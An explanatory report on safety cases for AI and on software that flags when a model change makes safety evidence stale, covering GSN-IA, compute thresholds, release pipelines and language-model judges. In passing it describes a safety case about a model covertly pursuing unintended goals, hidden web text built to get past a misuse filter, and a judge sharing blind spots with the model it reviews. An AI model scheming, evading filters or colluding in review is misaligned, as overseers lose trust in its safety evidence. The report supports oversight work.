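# Risks of Letting Automated Tools Decide When AI Safety Evidence Is Still Valid

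## Safety evidence and what a model change does to it

AI developers back their claims about a model's safety with tests, studies and reviews. A later change to the model, or to the way people use it, can invalidate some of that evidence. Software can record which evidence supports which claim and notify someone when a change puts a piece of evidence in doubt. Such tools could catch outdated evidence that a busy team would miss. But people could also stop asking whether the evidence still holds because they assume the software has settled the question.

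The evidence belongs to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil, the railways and high-rise housing followed, each after its own disasters. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) connects the practice to a shift in regulation, in which the regulator sets a safety goal and the operator has to show how it meets it. The paper also reports that industries adopted safety cases because the idea looked sound, without conclusive evidence that it works, and that a safety case can degenerate into paperwork.

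AI companies are only starting to borrow the safety case method. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". Google DeepMind has published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common three-part scheme for safety cases. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Evidence is the material that establishes the facts, such as test results or simulations. An evidence item is a single test result, study, review or analysis. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

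In the DeepMind case, for example, the main claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps. The first is that a model would need both stealth on the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning a grasp of what it is and where it is running, to cause such harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. The evidence for the second step consists of tests on proxy tasks, which are smaller tasks that stand in for the real ones.

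This structure determines how much the claim depends on any one item. If the stealth tests became worthless, the situational awareness tests could still support the claim, provided they were strong enough alone. But if the first step of the argument were wrong, no amount of new test results would save the claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges that first step. It cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any stealth. A tool that tracks only evidence items would have missed this weakness because it was in the argument.

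AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, expects safety cases for AI to draw on experiments, mathematical arguments, facts about the company and its deployment, and failed attacks by a red team, a group whose job is to break the safeguards. Failed attacks count as evidence only if the red team was capable and had good reason to try, so a safety case that relies on them must also include an argument that both conditions were met.

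### Why a test result does not travel

In older safety engineering, once engineers had validated a system against fixed requirements, the safety justification stayed mostly unchanged until the next design change or certification. Lee and colleagues list several reasons why AI breaks this pattern. Developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training it. The model's behaviour changes with the wording of its instructions. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may not control when that model changes, or even hear about it.

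A tester also examines more than a model. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for linking AI test results to deployment decisions, defines the object of the test as a configured system: the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, data sources, memory and safeguards, in a particular setting. On this view, evidence supports a claim only for the configuration, conditions and period tested. A model change is therefore any change to a deployed AI system's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), instructions, tools, safeguards or use.

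If testers run a system *n* times and see no failures, they can conclude at confidence level *c* that its true failure rate is below 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*). At 95% confidence, it takes 299 trials without a failure to put the rate below 1 in 100, and 2,995 to put it below 1 in 1,000. Srivastava requires the trials to be independent and to come from the conditions in which the system really operates. A new model version has had no trials, so strictly speaking the formula gives no bound for it. Anyone who carries the old figure over is assuming that the change made no difference.

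That assumption sometimes holds. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 scored evaluations of six leading models, run both directly and through three scaffolds (software that wraps a model and organises its work). Two of the scaffolds moved the pooled safety scores by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a task among several calls to the model and merges the answers, lowered them by 7.3 points. The effect of this third scaffold varied widely between models. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points under it, while Llama 4 gained 18.8.

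The scaffold that caused the drop removed the multiple-choice options from most of the sub-questions, so part of the drop probably reflects a change in the test rather than in the model. Either way, the bare model's score no longer describes the model with the scaffold.

Safety cases do not always define what they cover. The reviewers of the DeepMind case could not tell whether "the AI model" meant the bare language model or the model with its tools, memory and guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it, because it relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which DeepMind is presumably trying to build. Software can compare a new configuration with the old one only if someone recorded the old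 one.

### Three ways evidence goes stale

Stale evidence was sound by the standards in use when it was gathered, but it no longer supports its claim. Evidence can become stale in three ways.

The most obvious reason safety evidence becomes invalid is that the system changes. Srivastava gives a hypothetical example in which a company installs a major update to the model underlying a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The update invalidates one piece of evidence that depended critically on the old model, but doesn't affect evidence that doesn't depend on the model. A test showing that the company's server blocks refunds above a limit, whatever the model writes, could still be valid after the update.

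Safety evidence can also become outdated when the system stays the same but its use or surroundings change. For example, a hospital might test a chatbot on booking appointments and later let patients ask it about drug doses. The chatbot would still pass every old test. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a paper on validating AI agents, calls this "evidence decay" and notes that a claim can become stale "without the system ever failing a release-time test". Engineers faced the same problem before AI. In *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*, de la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2016) cite the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 as a case of badly managed changes to assumptions and operating conditions.

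The third way is that knowledge changes, as when a better method shows that an old test was weak. Many safety tests use a second AI model to grade the answers, and *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) examined how much the grader's instructions matter. The same grading model, given twelve versions of the instructions, rated between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful. Across the models in the study, rewording alone, with structure and framing held constant, produced most of the variation. A developer who had reported the 13.3% in good faith would now have much weaker evidence, even though neither the model nor its use had changed. Gringras similarly found that a cruder grader, which scored by keywords, would have created, reversed or overstated four of that study's five exploratory findings.

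Software can detect some of these causes more easily than others. A new model version is normally recorded in a change log, and a new group of users might show up in a list of permissions. But another laboratory's paper on unreliable graders doesn't appear in the developer's own systems, so somebody has to read it and recognize that it affects the safety evidence. A tool that monitors only changes to the system would therefore miss evidence that had become stale for either of the other two reasons.

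Recent evidence can also be bad, since a test run yesterday can use a bad grader. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) calls for "temporal validity", meaning a check on whether earlier evidence is still sufficient today. Researchers have not settled when a developer should make this check. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) said more research was needed on when and how to update a safety case after deployment, and *Beyond Component Testing* still calls for explicit conditions under which evidence expires.

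### Four acts that look like one

An invalidation flag is an automatic notice that an evidence item may have become stale, but it does not confirm that the item is stale. The flag is based on trace links, which are recorded dependencies between parts of the system and the claims or evidence about them. The reviewer is the person who decides what to do about a flag or a model change.

Between a change and its consequences lie four separate acts. In the refund example they look like this:

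1. Detecting the change. Someone or something notices that the company has replaced the model.
2. Judging that it affects evidence. The old manipulation tests, in which testers tried to talk the agent into improper refunds, may not hold for the new model.
3. Withdrawing the evidence. The company stops counting those tests in support of its claim.
4. Allowing the model to run anyway, or not. The company keeps the agent online, limits it to small refunds, or switches it off.

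It is easy to move from one of these acts to the next without noticing. De la Vara and colleagues define the analysis of a change's impact on safety evidence as trying to identify the change's potential consequences, which may include adding, modifying or revoking evidence. Their definition mostly describes the second act. Revoking the evidence is a further step, and so is running the system without it.

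Srivastava's design separates the acts more carefully than most everyday talk does. For each evidence item, a register lists the claim it supports, the exact configuration tested, the date, an owner, the next review date and the components on which the item depends. When a component changes, the register assigns one of four outcomes: no effect, review by a person, retest, or invalid. The separation is useful when an item is marked "retest", because nobody may use the item for a new decision until the test has run again, but it can still support the existing permission to operate until a stated deadline, so the system can keep running. If an item that supports the permission is marked "retest" or "invalid", the register reports that a decision is due, and a person with authority must review the permission and make that decision.

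That division is incomplete, because another of Srivastava's rules bars full deployment while a claim about a serious harm is unresolved, and a claim becomes unresolved once its supporting evidence is invalid. If software marks the evidence invalid, a person still signs the decision, but the company can't carry on as before unless someone restricts the system or records an exception. The scheme is also an untested proposal by a single author. It shows how a company could separate the acts, but not whether reviewers would keep them separate under pressure.

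### When does the tool decide?

De la Vara and colleagues surveyed people in aerospace, rail and other safety-critical industries, using five levels to describe how much of this work software does. They based the levels on the general model of automation in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). Most of the people surveyed still did the work largely by hand.

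| Level | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | Nothing | Reads documents and asks colleagues |
| Decision support available | Offers search and well-organised storage | Narrows down the possible effects and judges them |
| Semi-automated recommendations | Suggests items that the change might affect | Must confirm the suggestions |
| Highly automated recommendations | Reports which items the change affects | May veto the result |
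| Automatic impact analysis | Determines which items the change affects | Takes no part |

On a literal reading, the tool decides only in the bottom row, automatic impact analysis. There it decides whether a change affects the evidence, which is the second act. A person could still have the power to stop the model.

In practice the line probably sits one row higher. Highly automated recommendations stand unless somebody objects, so a busy reviewer who does nothing has let the tool decide. Semi-automated recommendations don't count until a person confirms them, which is a good reason to prefer confirmation to a veto where the stakes are high.

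Confirmation also has a gap. Suppose a safety case contains 200 evidence items and the software suggests that a model change affects six. The reviewer judges those six, but nobody checks the software's implicit verdict of "no effect" on the other 194. The reviewer is free to search through them, as at the manual level, but nothing on the screen gives any reason to. The tool has therefore decided on those items, even though this level of automation officially leaves the decision to a human.

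Parasuraman and colleagues cautioned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". One reviewer might start from the six flagged items and look for a seventh, while another might confirm the six and close the ticket. The log could look identical in both cases, even though the flags added to the first reviewer's judgement and replaced the second's. Which of these happens when people work with such a tool every day?

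## How a tool decides which evidence a change affects

If a tool lists six pieces of evidence as affected by a change, whether a reviewer looks for a seventh depends partly on how the tool chose those six. Tools usually follow recorded dependencies from the changed part of the system to the evidence. Engineers developed this method for systems with separate, named parts, such as reactors and cars, and it works less well for a neural network.

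### Damage and recovery

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (Kelly and McDermid, 2001) described the basic process, following discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. Safety cases were long, and engineers had trouble seeing how one change would affect the rest of the argument. Some changes looked harmless but weren't. Often nobody had written down the assumptions behind a claim, so a later engineer had to reconstruct them.

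The method starts with a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which shows a safety case as boxes joined by lines. A goal is a claim, and a solution is an item of evidence. A strategy is the reasoning that splits a claim into smaller claims, and a context element records an assumption or a definition.

An engineer then handles a change in two phases. In the damage phase, the engineer notices the change, finds the element of the diagram it challenges, and follows the lines to see which claims might no longer hold. In the recovery phase, the engineer chooses a repair and works down from the highest damaged claim to the evidence. The repair may damage another part of the argument, so the engineer may have to repeat both phases.

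Kelly and McDermid's main example is a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The safety case claims that the computer responds within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code put the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest time in tests was 2.4 seconds. Then someone discovers a flaw in the analysis software. The 2.7-second claim loses its support, which puts the 5-second claim in doubt, although the tests still support the 5-second claim. The engineer could accept the weaker argument, postpone repairing it, find different evidence, or rerun the analysis with corrected software. Kelly and McDermid think rerunning the analysis is probably best.

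Here the evidence became stale because knowledge changed, so software could follow the lines only after someone had noticed the flaw.

A challenge to an evidence item spreads up to every claim that rests on it. A challenge to an assumption also spreads down, because everything beneath a claim inherits that claim's assumptions. These rules deliberately flag everything the change might affect, and the engineer decides which effects are real. Kelly and McDermid built the rules into a program called the Safety Argument Manager, but they insisted that the assessment itself "cannot be performed mechanically".

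They also suggested that engineers record why they judged an item unaffected, since a wrong "no impact" decision can hide the consequences of a change. These records would cover flagged items that a reviewer dismisses, but they wouldn't help with the 194 items in the earlier example that the software never flagged.

### From a changed part to a marked claim

*Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2017) turns most of the damage phase into an algorithm called GSN-IA (IA stands for impact assessment). The algorithm takes descriptions of the old and new systems, a list of the parts that engineers added, deleted or modified, the existing safety case, and the trace links between the old system and the safety case. It also needs a slicer, a program that works out which parts of a system depend on a given part.

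GSN-IA gives every element of the safety case one of three marks:

- **Revise** means that the element refers to something that has changed, so its content may need rewriting. If programmers rename a function, a claim that uses the old name now refers to something that doesn't exist.
- **Recheck** means that the element still makes sense as written but may no longer be true, or may no longer be valid as evidence.
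- **Reuse** means that the algorithm found no path from the change to the element.

The running example is a car's power sliding door, which must not move when the car is travelling faster than 15 km/h. A control unit checks the speed before it powers the door's motor. A second, independent switch cuts the power above the same speed. Suppose the designers remove this second switch. GSN-IA then works as follows:

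1. The slicer looks for other parts that the removal might affect. It finds the control unit, because the design diagram connects it to the switch.
2. GSN-IA follows the trace links from these parts into the safety case. Elements that link directly to the deleted switch go on the "revise" list, and elements that link to any affected part go on the "recheck" list.
3. The algorithm spreads the impact through the safety case. From an element on the "revise" list, it takes one step to the direct neighbours and adds them to the "recheck" list. From an element on the "recheck" list, it climbs from evidence to claim and from claim to higher claim until it finds nothing new.
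4. It marks both lists, and everything left over gets "reuse".

In this case, GSN-IA marks the four requirements that mention the switch, and the four evidence items that support them, as "revise". It marks four other elements as "recheck", including the requirement that the control unit must not power the motor at speed. That requirement doesn't mention the switch, so a person searching the document for "switch" could have missed it.

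Both "revise" and "recheck" are invalidation flags, while "reuse" is the unchecked verdict of "no effect".

### What soundness does and doesn't guarantee

Kokaly and colleagues call GSN-IA sound, meaning that it flags every element that a change affects. Let *I* be the set of elements that a change really affects and *F* the set that the tool flags. The tool is sound if *I* ⊆ *F*. Missed invalidations are stale evidence items in *I* but not in *F*, and false flags are evidence items in *F* but not in *I*. Soundness rules out missed invalidations but doesn't limit false flags, so a tool that flagged the entire safety case after every change would be sound.

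The doctoral thesis *Managing Assurance Cases in Model Based Software Systems* (Kokaly, 2019) gives a proof that a general version of the algorithm finds every affected element of the safety case. An affected element must refer to the changed part, refer to another part that the change affects, or depend on another affected element. The algorithm finds the first kind through the trace links, the second with the slicer, and the third through the rules for spreading effects between elements.

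The proof is valid, but it assumes that the trace links and the list of changes are complete and that the slicer finds every dependency. It also defines "affected" in terms of those three routes, so a test that relies on an unrecorded fact about the system doesn't count as affected, even if the change does affect it. The proof covers only modified and deleted parts. Kokaly leaves it to the engineer to work out what an added part requires.

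GSN-IA also treats every claim as either true or false, and Kokaly and colleagues leave degrees of confidence for later work. This matters for AI, where much of the evidence is statistical. An update might leave a claim true but make the developer less sure of it, and GSN-IA has no mark for that. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a method that raises or lowers confidence in a claim as evidence comes in from the running system. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose reopening a claim when its confidence score falls below a set level, such as 0.95, though someone still has to choose that level.

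Kokaly tried the method on a system that keeps a car in its lane, using a safety case with 100 elements. Removing the audible alarm flagged 14 elements. Modifying the path prediction system flagged 20, even though no element linked to it directly, because the slicer reached them through other parts. Changes to two shutdown functions flagged 24 and 28 elements.

Kokaly puts the saving in effort at 72% to 82% compared with rechecking all 100 elements, but admits that this comparison is a worst case, since a competent engineer wouldn't normally check everything. A bigger problem is that Kokaly wrote the safety case and made the trace links by hand, including only the apparent ones, so the study didn't meet the proof's condition that the links be complete. The study also didn't compare the flags with an independent judgement of which elements the changes affected. It therefore shows that the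 tool can narrow a search, but not how often the tool misses an affected element.

### How to get fewer false flags

False flags arise because a dependency shows only that a change could matter. According to a survey that Abeywickrama and colleagues cite, this sort of analysis tends to be overly pessimistic in practice. Kokaly and colleagues suggest six ways to make GSN-IA more precise, all of which give it more information.

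One technique is to record which kinds of change each trace link is sensitive to. Suppose the software describes the car door as either "open" or "closed", and the designers add a third state, "stuck". The tool can skip a claim about what happens when the door is "open", because the new state doesn't affect it. But it must flag a claim about what happens when the door is "not closed", because that now includes a stuck door.

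Another technique separates rewriting the safety case from rechecking its claims, whereas in the basic version every revision leads to a recheck. If engineers have only renamed a part, someone needs to update the name in the safety case, but nobody has to test the claim again because it is as true as before.

A third technique uses the logic of the argument. If a claim needs only one of several supports, losing one doesn't make it false. DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is structured this way, so if a change put only the stealth tests in doubt, this technique wouldn't flag the main claim. Kokaly and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in the argument might still fall, which their method doesn't account for. For a claim about severe harm, a reviewer would surely want to know that one of two supports had been lost.

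The paper estimates the benefit of only one technique, which links individual terms in a requirement to parts of the system instead of linking the requirement as a whole. In the small sliding door example, this reduced the estimated work from 48 units to 28, counting two units for a revision and one for a recheck. These figures were calculated rather than measured from engineers at work.

Most of these techniques also reduce false flags at the risk of missing evidence that a change has invalidated. They remove flags for kinds of change that an expert has declared irrelevant, so they are sound only if the expert is right. Because false flags use up reviewers' time and patience, a team under pressure will be tempted to make such declarations freely.

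### Three evidence items and three changes

Here is an invented example of how this could work for AI. A developer claims that its assistant gives novices no significant help in making a biological weapon. Three evidence items support the claim:

- **A capability test**, in which the model answered questions about laboratory work. It links to the model's weights.
- **A trial with novice users**, who planned a harmless stand-in task with or without the assistant. It also links to the weights. The testers switched the misuse filter off to see what the model could do without it.
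- **A red-team test of the misuse filter**, in which experts tried to get dangerous answers past it. It links to the filter and to the weights, because the experts attacked the filter with this particular model behind it.

All three tests took place without internet access. Everybody on the team knew this, and nobody wrote it down.

| Change | What the tool flags | What is really stale |
|---|---|---|
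| Fine-tuning the weights on customer-service chats | All three items | Unknown until someone investigates |
| Renaming the filter | The red-team test | Nothing |
| Adding web browsing | Nothing | Possibly all three items |

Fine-tuning changes the weights, and every item links to the weights, so GSN-IA flags every item. This may be correct, since training on customer-service chats could have made the model more sycophantic. The training may also have changed nothing that matters here. The tool can't determine which of these happened or which test to repeat first.

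Renaming the filter modifies a part that the red-team test refers to, so the tool marks the test "revise" and the claim above it "recheck". Someone should correct the name in the report, but the new name does not weaken the test, so this is a false flag. A tool that separated rewriting from rechecking would not have marked the claim "recheck".

Web browsing is the dangerous change because the assistant can now look up instructions it didn't know during the capability test, and it might give novices more help than it did in the trial. Web pages could also contain hidden text designed to get around the filter. But no old evidence refers to the browser, because it is a new part. GSN-IA can trace an added part to an existing one if the system diagram shows a dependency. In this example, the developer entered the browser as a separate tool, with no line to the weights or the filter, because neither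 had changed. Kokaly's later program, MMINT-A, wouldn't have followed such a line even if the developer had drawn one, because it starts only from modified and deleted parts.

The tool would have flagged all three items if the safety case had included one more entry, the assumption "the assistant has no internet access", linked to the system's network settings. Switching browsing on would then have challenged that assumption, and under Kelly and McDermid's rules the challenge would have spread to everything beneath it.

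But someone has to think of the assumption first. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording defeaters, which are conditions that would undermine a claim. In one example, unexpected turbulence higher up would undermine the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. The form has a space for events that should trigger another look, and for the assistant, one such event would be "gains internet access". Gohar and colleagues point out that existing frameworks for continuous monitoring need people to specify these triggers in advance and don't support changes of context.

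Some additions are easier to catch. In *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025) build parts of a safety case from formal templates. In one example, the software lists every alarm state in a system and creates a claim for each. After an update adds a fourth alarm state, the software lists the states again, detects that the argument covers only three, and marks it "revise". An AI developer could do the same with a list of the tools an assistant can use. The browser would then appear on the list without a matching claim.

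The method works only for arguments that come from templates. If engineers wrote part of an argument by hand, the method marks that part and everything beneath it "recheck", meaning the software can't determine whether the change affects them. That label is accurate, but in a safety case written in ordinary prose it would apply to nearly everything.

### When almost everything depends on the weights

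In a car, the slicer can distinguish the door switch from the headlights. A language model has billions of weights, and developers have no list of which ones handle biology and which handle refusing harmful requests. Any training run may alter many of them at once. The slicer therefore has to treat the weights as a single part, and most evidence about the model's behaviour depends on that part.

Kokaly discusses a similar difficulty with claims about a whole vehicle, such as a claim that passengers will survive 99.5% of collisions at 80 km/h. No single part of the car makes this true, so the algorithm flags the claim after any change, even a new headlight colour. A car's safety case has a few claims like this and many about individual parts. Most claims in a language model's safety case are probably about the whole model, so a sound tool ends up flagging most of the case after every training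 run.

Tracing is still useful for the software around the model. A developer can record which tests depend on a filter, a list of permissions or a spending limit, and can change these parts without any training. So a tool could tell a new permission from a new filter quite well but be unable to tell a trivial fine-tuning run from a dangerous one.

### Flagging by the size of the change

One way around the problem is to measure the size of each change and flag only those above a threshold. The tool could measure the computation used in extra training, or the difference between the old and new models' scores on a benchmark (a standard test). Some company policies and laws contain such thresholds.

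Such a rule is easy to automate because it needs no map of the network, but the size of a change doesn't determine its effect on safety. The figures below are invented to illustrate this problem.

| Update | Extra training compute | Change in benchmark score | Is the red-team test stale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the tone of answers | 0.01% | 0.1 points | No |
| Training the model to refuse less often | 0.02% | 0.3 points | Yes |
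| Extra mathematics training | 1% | 4 points | No |
| Extra biology training | 5% | 3 points | Yes |

With a threshold of 0.5% extra compute, the tool flags the mathematics and biology updates. The mathematics flag is false, and the tool misses the update that made the model refuse less often. Raising the threshold to 2% removes the false flag, but the tool still misses the refusal update. Lowering it to 0.015% catches both cases where the evidence is stale but keeps the false flag. No compute or benchmark threshold gets all four cases right.

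With any measure, raising the threshold can add misses but never false flags, and lowering it does the reverse. A developer can reduce both only by finding a measure that tracks the safety property more closely, such as a short version of the red-team test itself.

Some changes involve no training. The task-splitting scaffold in Gringras's experiments did not change the weights, so a rule based on compute would not have flagged it. A rule triggered by a 10-point drop in the pooled score would have missed it too, because averaging obscured a much larger loss by one model on the sycophancy test.

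Small updates can also add up. Ten updates of 0.4% each would all pass under a 0.5% threshold, although together they amount to 4%. The tool should therefore compare each new model with the version the testers examined, not with the previous version.

A tool could use tracing for the surrounding software and size rules for the weights. This would reduce the number of flags after routine training, but the developer would have to accept some misses. GSN-IA instead accepts false flags to avoid misses.

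### Pipelines that act on the flags

Most safety case software does less than GSN-IA. For the thesis, Kokaly and colleagues assessed 37 tools in 2018, using the tools' documentation. About half let people edit a safety case but gave no guidance on what a change affected. Another 41% could track linked material, warn users about changes or show the possible effects of changes. Two could update a safety case automatically.

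Newer proposals for AI also connect the evidence to the system that releases the software. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes storing each test result as a machine-readable record of the property tested, the method, the result and the conditions. The record also contains a hash of the model, which is a short code calculated from the model's file. If the file changes, the code no longer matches, so nobody can attach an old result to a new model unnoticed.

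When a component changes, the pipeline finds everything that depends on it and rechecks only those items. It then compares the results with a written policy and returns "go" or "no go". In Zhao's comparison with traditional safety engineering, this automatic policy replaces human approval. A pipeline like this can perform all four acts, from detecting a change to deciding whether the system may run.

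Zhao illustrates the design with a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection holds 8,000 documents with an accuracy score of 0.95, and the company adds 2,000 with a score of 0.80. The pipeline doesn't test the combined collection. It calculates a weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

This is a reasonable estimate for the collection, but users don't ask about every document equally often. If half of their questions concern the new documents, the average accuracy behind the answers is 0.875. The pipeline would have replaced stale evidence with a calculation that assumes people still use the system the same way.

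Rules that look cautious can fail too. For a system in which several models vote, Zhao suggests that a conservative rule might give the whole group the score of its weakest member. But if three models are each right 60% of the time, the group can score lower than any of them. This happens if all three are right on the same 40% of cases and only one is right on each remaining case, because the majority is then right only 40% of the time.

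After release, Zhao's pipeline keeps checking a sample of the chatbot's answers. In the illustration, the error rate rises from 2% to 5%. This exceeds the policy's 3% limit, so the pipeline alerts the engineers. It also exceeds a 4% limit, so the pipeline restores the previous version without waiting for anyone. Going back to an earlier version is usually safer than letting a new one continue, so an automatic rollback is easier to defend than an automatic release, which needs much stronger evidence.

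Zhao recognises that some judgements can't be expressed as a number and proposes that policies could also require a signed review from an expert. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a framework that would sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain after a change. They similarly divide the work, so that software could repeat the checks that take little effort while people handle the complex or high-stakes ones. So far they have built only the part that operates during design, which they demonstrate on a robot that inspects nuclear storage sites. Lee and colleagues list what is missing for the largest AI systems, including common standards for tools and a way to handle the constant flow of new evidence.

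### AI models as judges of safety arguments

Tracing needs links and templates, but a language model can work from ordinary prose. It could compare a description of a change, such as adding web browsing, with a safety case and flag a conflict with an assumption that nobody had linked to anything. This could help human reviewers. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, and reviewers of large cases sometimes check the presentation more carefully than the argument.

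In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can review safety cases and similar arguments. They turned established review criteria into formal rules describing possible problems and fixes, then included these rules in the instructions for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models reviewed cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing, and returned written comments on the problems they found.

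Most of the models did relatively well, with DeepSeek-R1 first and GPT-4.1 second. But the models sometimes made things up or gave advice too general to be useful, and Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. Today's models are much stronger than these four, so the results probably understate what an AI judge can now do.

However, the study's scores are hard to apply to stale evidence. Yu and colleagues scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and a review can score well on all three without mentioning the one test that a model change has invalidated. The models also reviewed a finished argument and didn't have to work out how a change had affected it. A more direct experiment would take safety cases from before a change, have experts identify the stale items, and count how many of these the judge found and how many valid items it wrongly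 flagged.

The share of stale items a judge catches and the share of valid items it wrongly flags both matter. Suppose that a change makes 6 of 200 evidence items stale, and that a judge catches 90% of stale items but also flags 10% of valid ones. On average, it would raise about 25 flags, of which only about 5 would be correct. Over two such changes, it would probably miss at least one stale item.

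An AI judge also creates new dependencies. Its verdicts may shift with the wording of its instructions, as the verdicts of AI graders did in safety tests. A verdict used in the safety case becomes an evidence item that depends on the judge's weights and instructions, so an update to the judge can make its old verdicts stale even if the model under review hasn't changed.

The most serious concern is that the judge and the model under review may have the same blind spots. If two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same flaw only 1% of the time. If they always miss the same flaws, the figure stays at 10%. Two models from one developer may have been trained in similar ways on much of the same data, so their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. If the judge is a copy of the model under review, a fault in that model could also affect the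 verdict on it.

Using a judge from another developer should help, but models from different companies are also trained on overlapping text. Developers could measure how much judges' mistakes overlap by giving several judges the same flawed safety cases and counting the flaws that all of them miss.

AI may also shape the evidence before any judge reads it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases assume that people manage changes, while AI tools may now select, summarise or produce the evidence. If a summary doesn't mention that a trial took place offline, a human reviewer or AI judge who reads only the summary can't tell that web browsing has made the trial stale.

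## Who decides today when evidence must be renewed

At the leading AI companies, people still decide whether a changed model needs new safety evidence. They usually do so when a set date arrives, a release is planned, or a colleague judges that the model has become more dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing organisation METR, lists timelines for evaluation among the elements that developers' policies share. The wording of those timelines matters for automation, because a program can check whether six months have passed, but someone would have to define "significantly" more capable as a measurement before a program could check for it.

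### Dates and judgements

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. Each report covers all of the company's publicly released models and some riskier internal ones, but Anthropic doesn't publish one with each new release.

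Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses risks that "significantly exceed" those of the models already analysed. The rule for internal models covers only the risks from a model pursuing its own goals in a high-stakes setting and from AI automating research.

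The policy does not quantify "significantly", so someone at the company has to judge. Anthropic has acknowledged that such judgements are hard. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added on the policy's web page that ruling this out "requires assessments that are more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

For a public model, the trigger also depends only on capability. Suppose Anthropic retrained a model so that it refused fewer requests. The model would be no more capable than before, so the rule wouldn't require a separate analysis before the next Risk Report, even if the old red-team results had become worthless. Each report describes the company's models and safeguards as they were up to 30 days before publication, so a change made just after that date could go about seven months before a report had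 to cover it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee, approves relevant development and deployment decisions, so people inside the company might review the change much sooner.

OpenAI sets a broader trigger in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers "systemic" risks, such as a model materially contributing to an incident that kills more than 50 people. For each model subject to the EU's AI Act, the company promises to update its report if it has good reason to think that its case for accepting the systemic risks "has been materially undermined". It gives three examples: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

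OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. Separately, the company "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model, but that wording doesn't require it to.

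The table applies both companies' rules, on a plain reading, to changes like those in the earlier sections.

| Change | Does Anthropic owe a separate analysis? | Does OpenAI owe an updated report? |
|---|---|---|
| Training that makes the model refuse less often | No, unless it also judges the model significantly more capable | Yes, if it believes the change has materially undermined its case |
| Adding web browsing | Only if it counts the browser towards the model's capability and judges the gain significant | Yes, if the new integration materially increases risk |
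| New research showing that an old test used an unreliable grader | No | Yes, if it believes the research has materially undermined its case, though its examples don't include this |

Most of the answers depend on a condition that only a person can judge. A tool could still help by notifying that person of the change and listing the tests it might affect.

Under OpenAI's framework, the company also records why it accepts a model's risks and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. These conditions are close to the defeaters that Gohar and colleagues want developers to write down. Software could monitor any that an engineer had linked to the system's settings, but the framework doesn't describe any such link.

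### Exact rules that developers gave up

Developers used to have more exact triggers. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, set a goal of retesting models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation combined with gains in efficiency) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Software could have applied that rule with little help.

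The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework put more weight on what a model can do. Once a model reached a critical capability level, at which it could cause severe harm without further safeguards, the company would review a safety case before releasing the model. It extended these reviews to large-scale internal use. A governance body within the company would decide whether the case was adequate. A person would have to interpret the test results before anyone knew whether a review was due.

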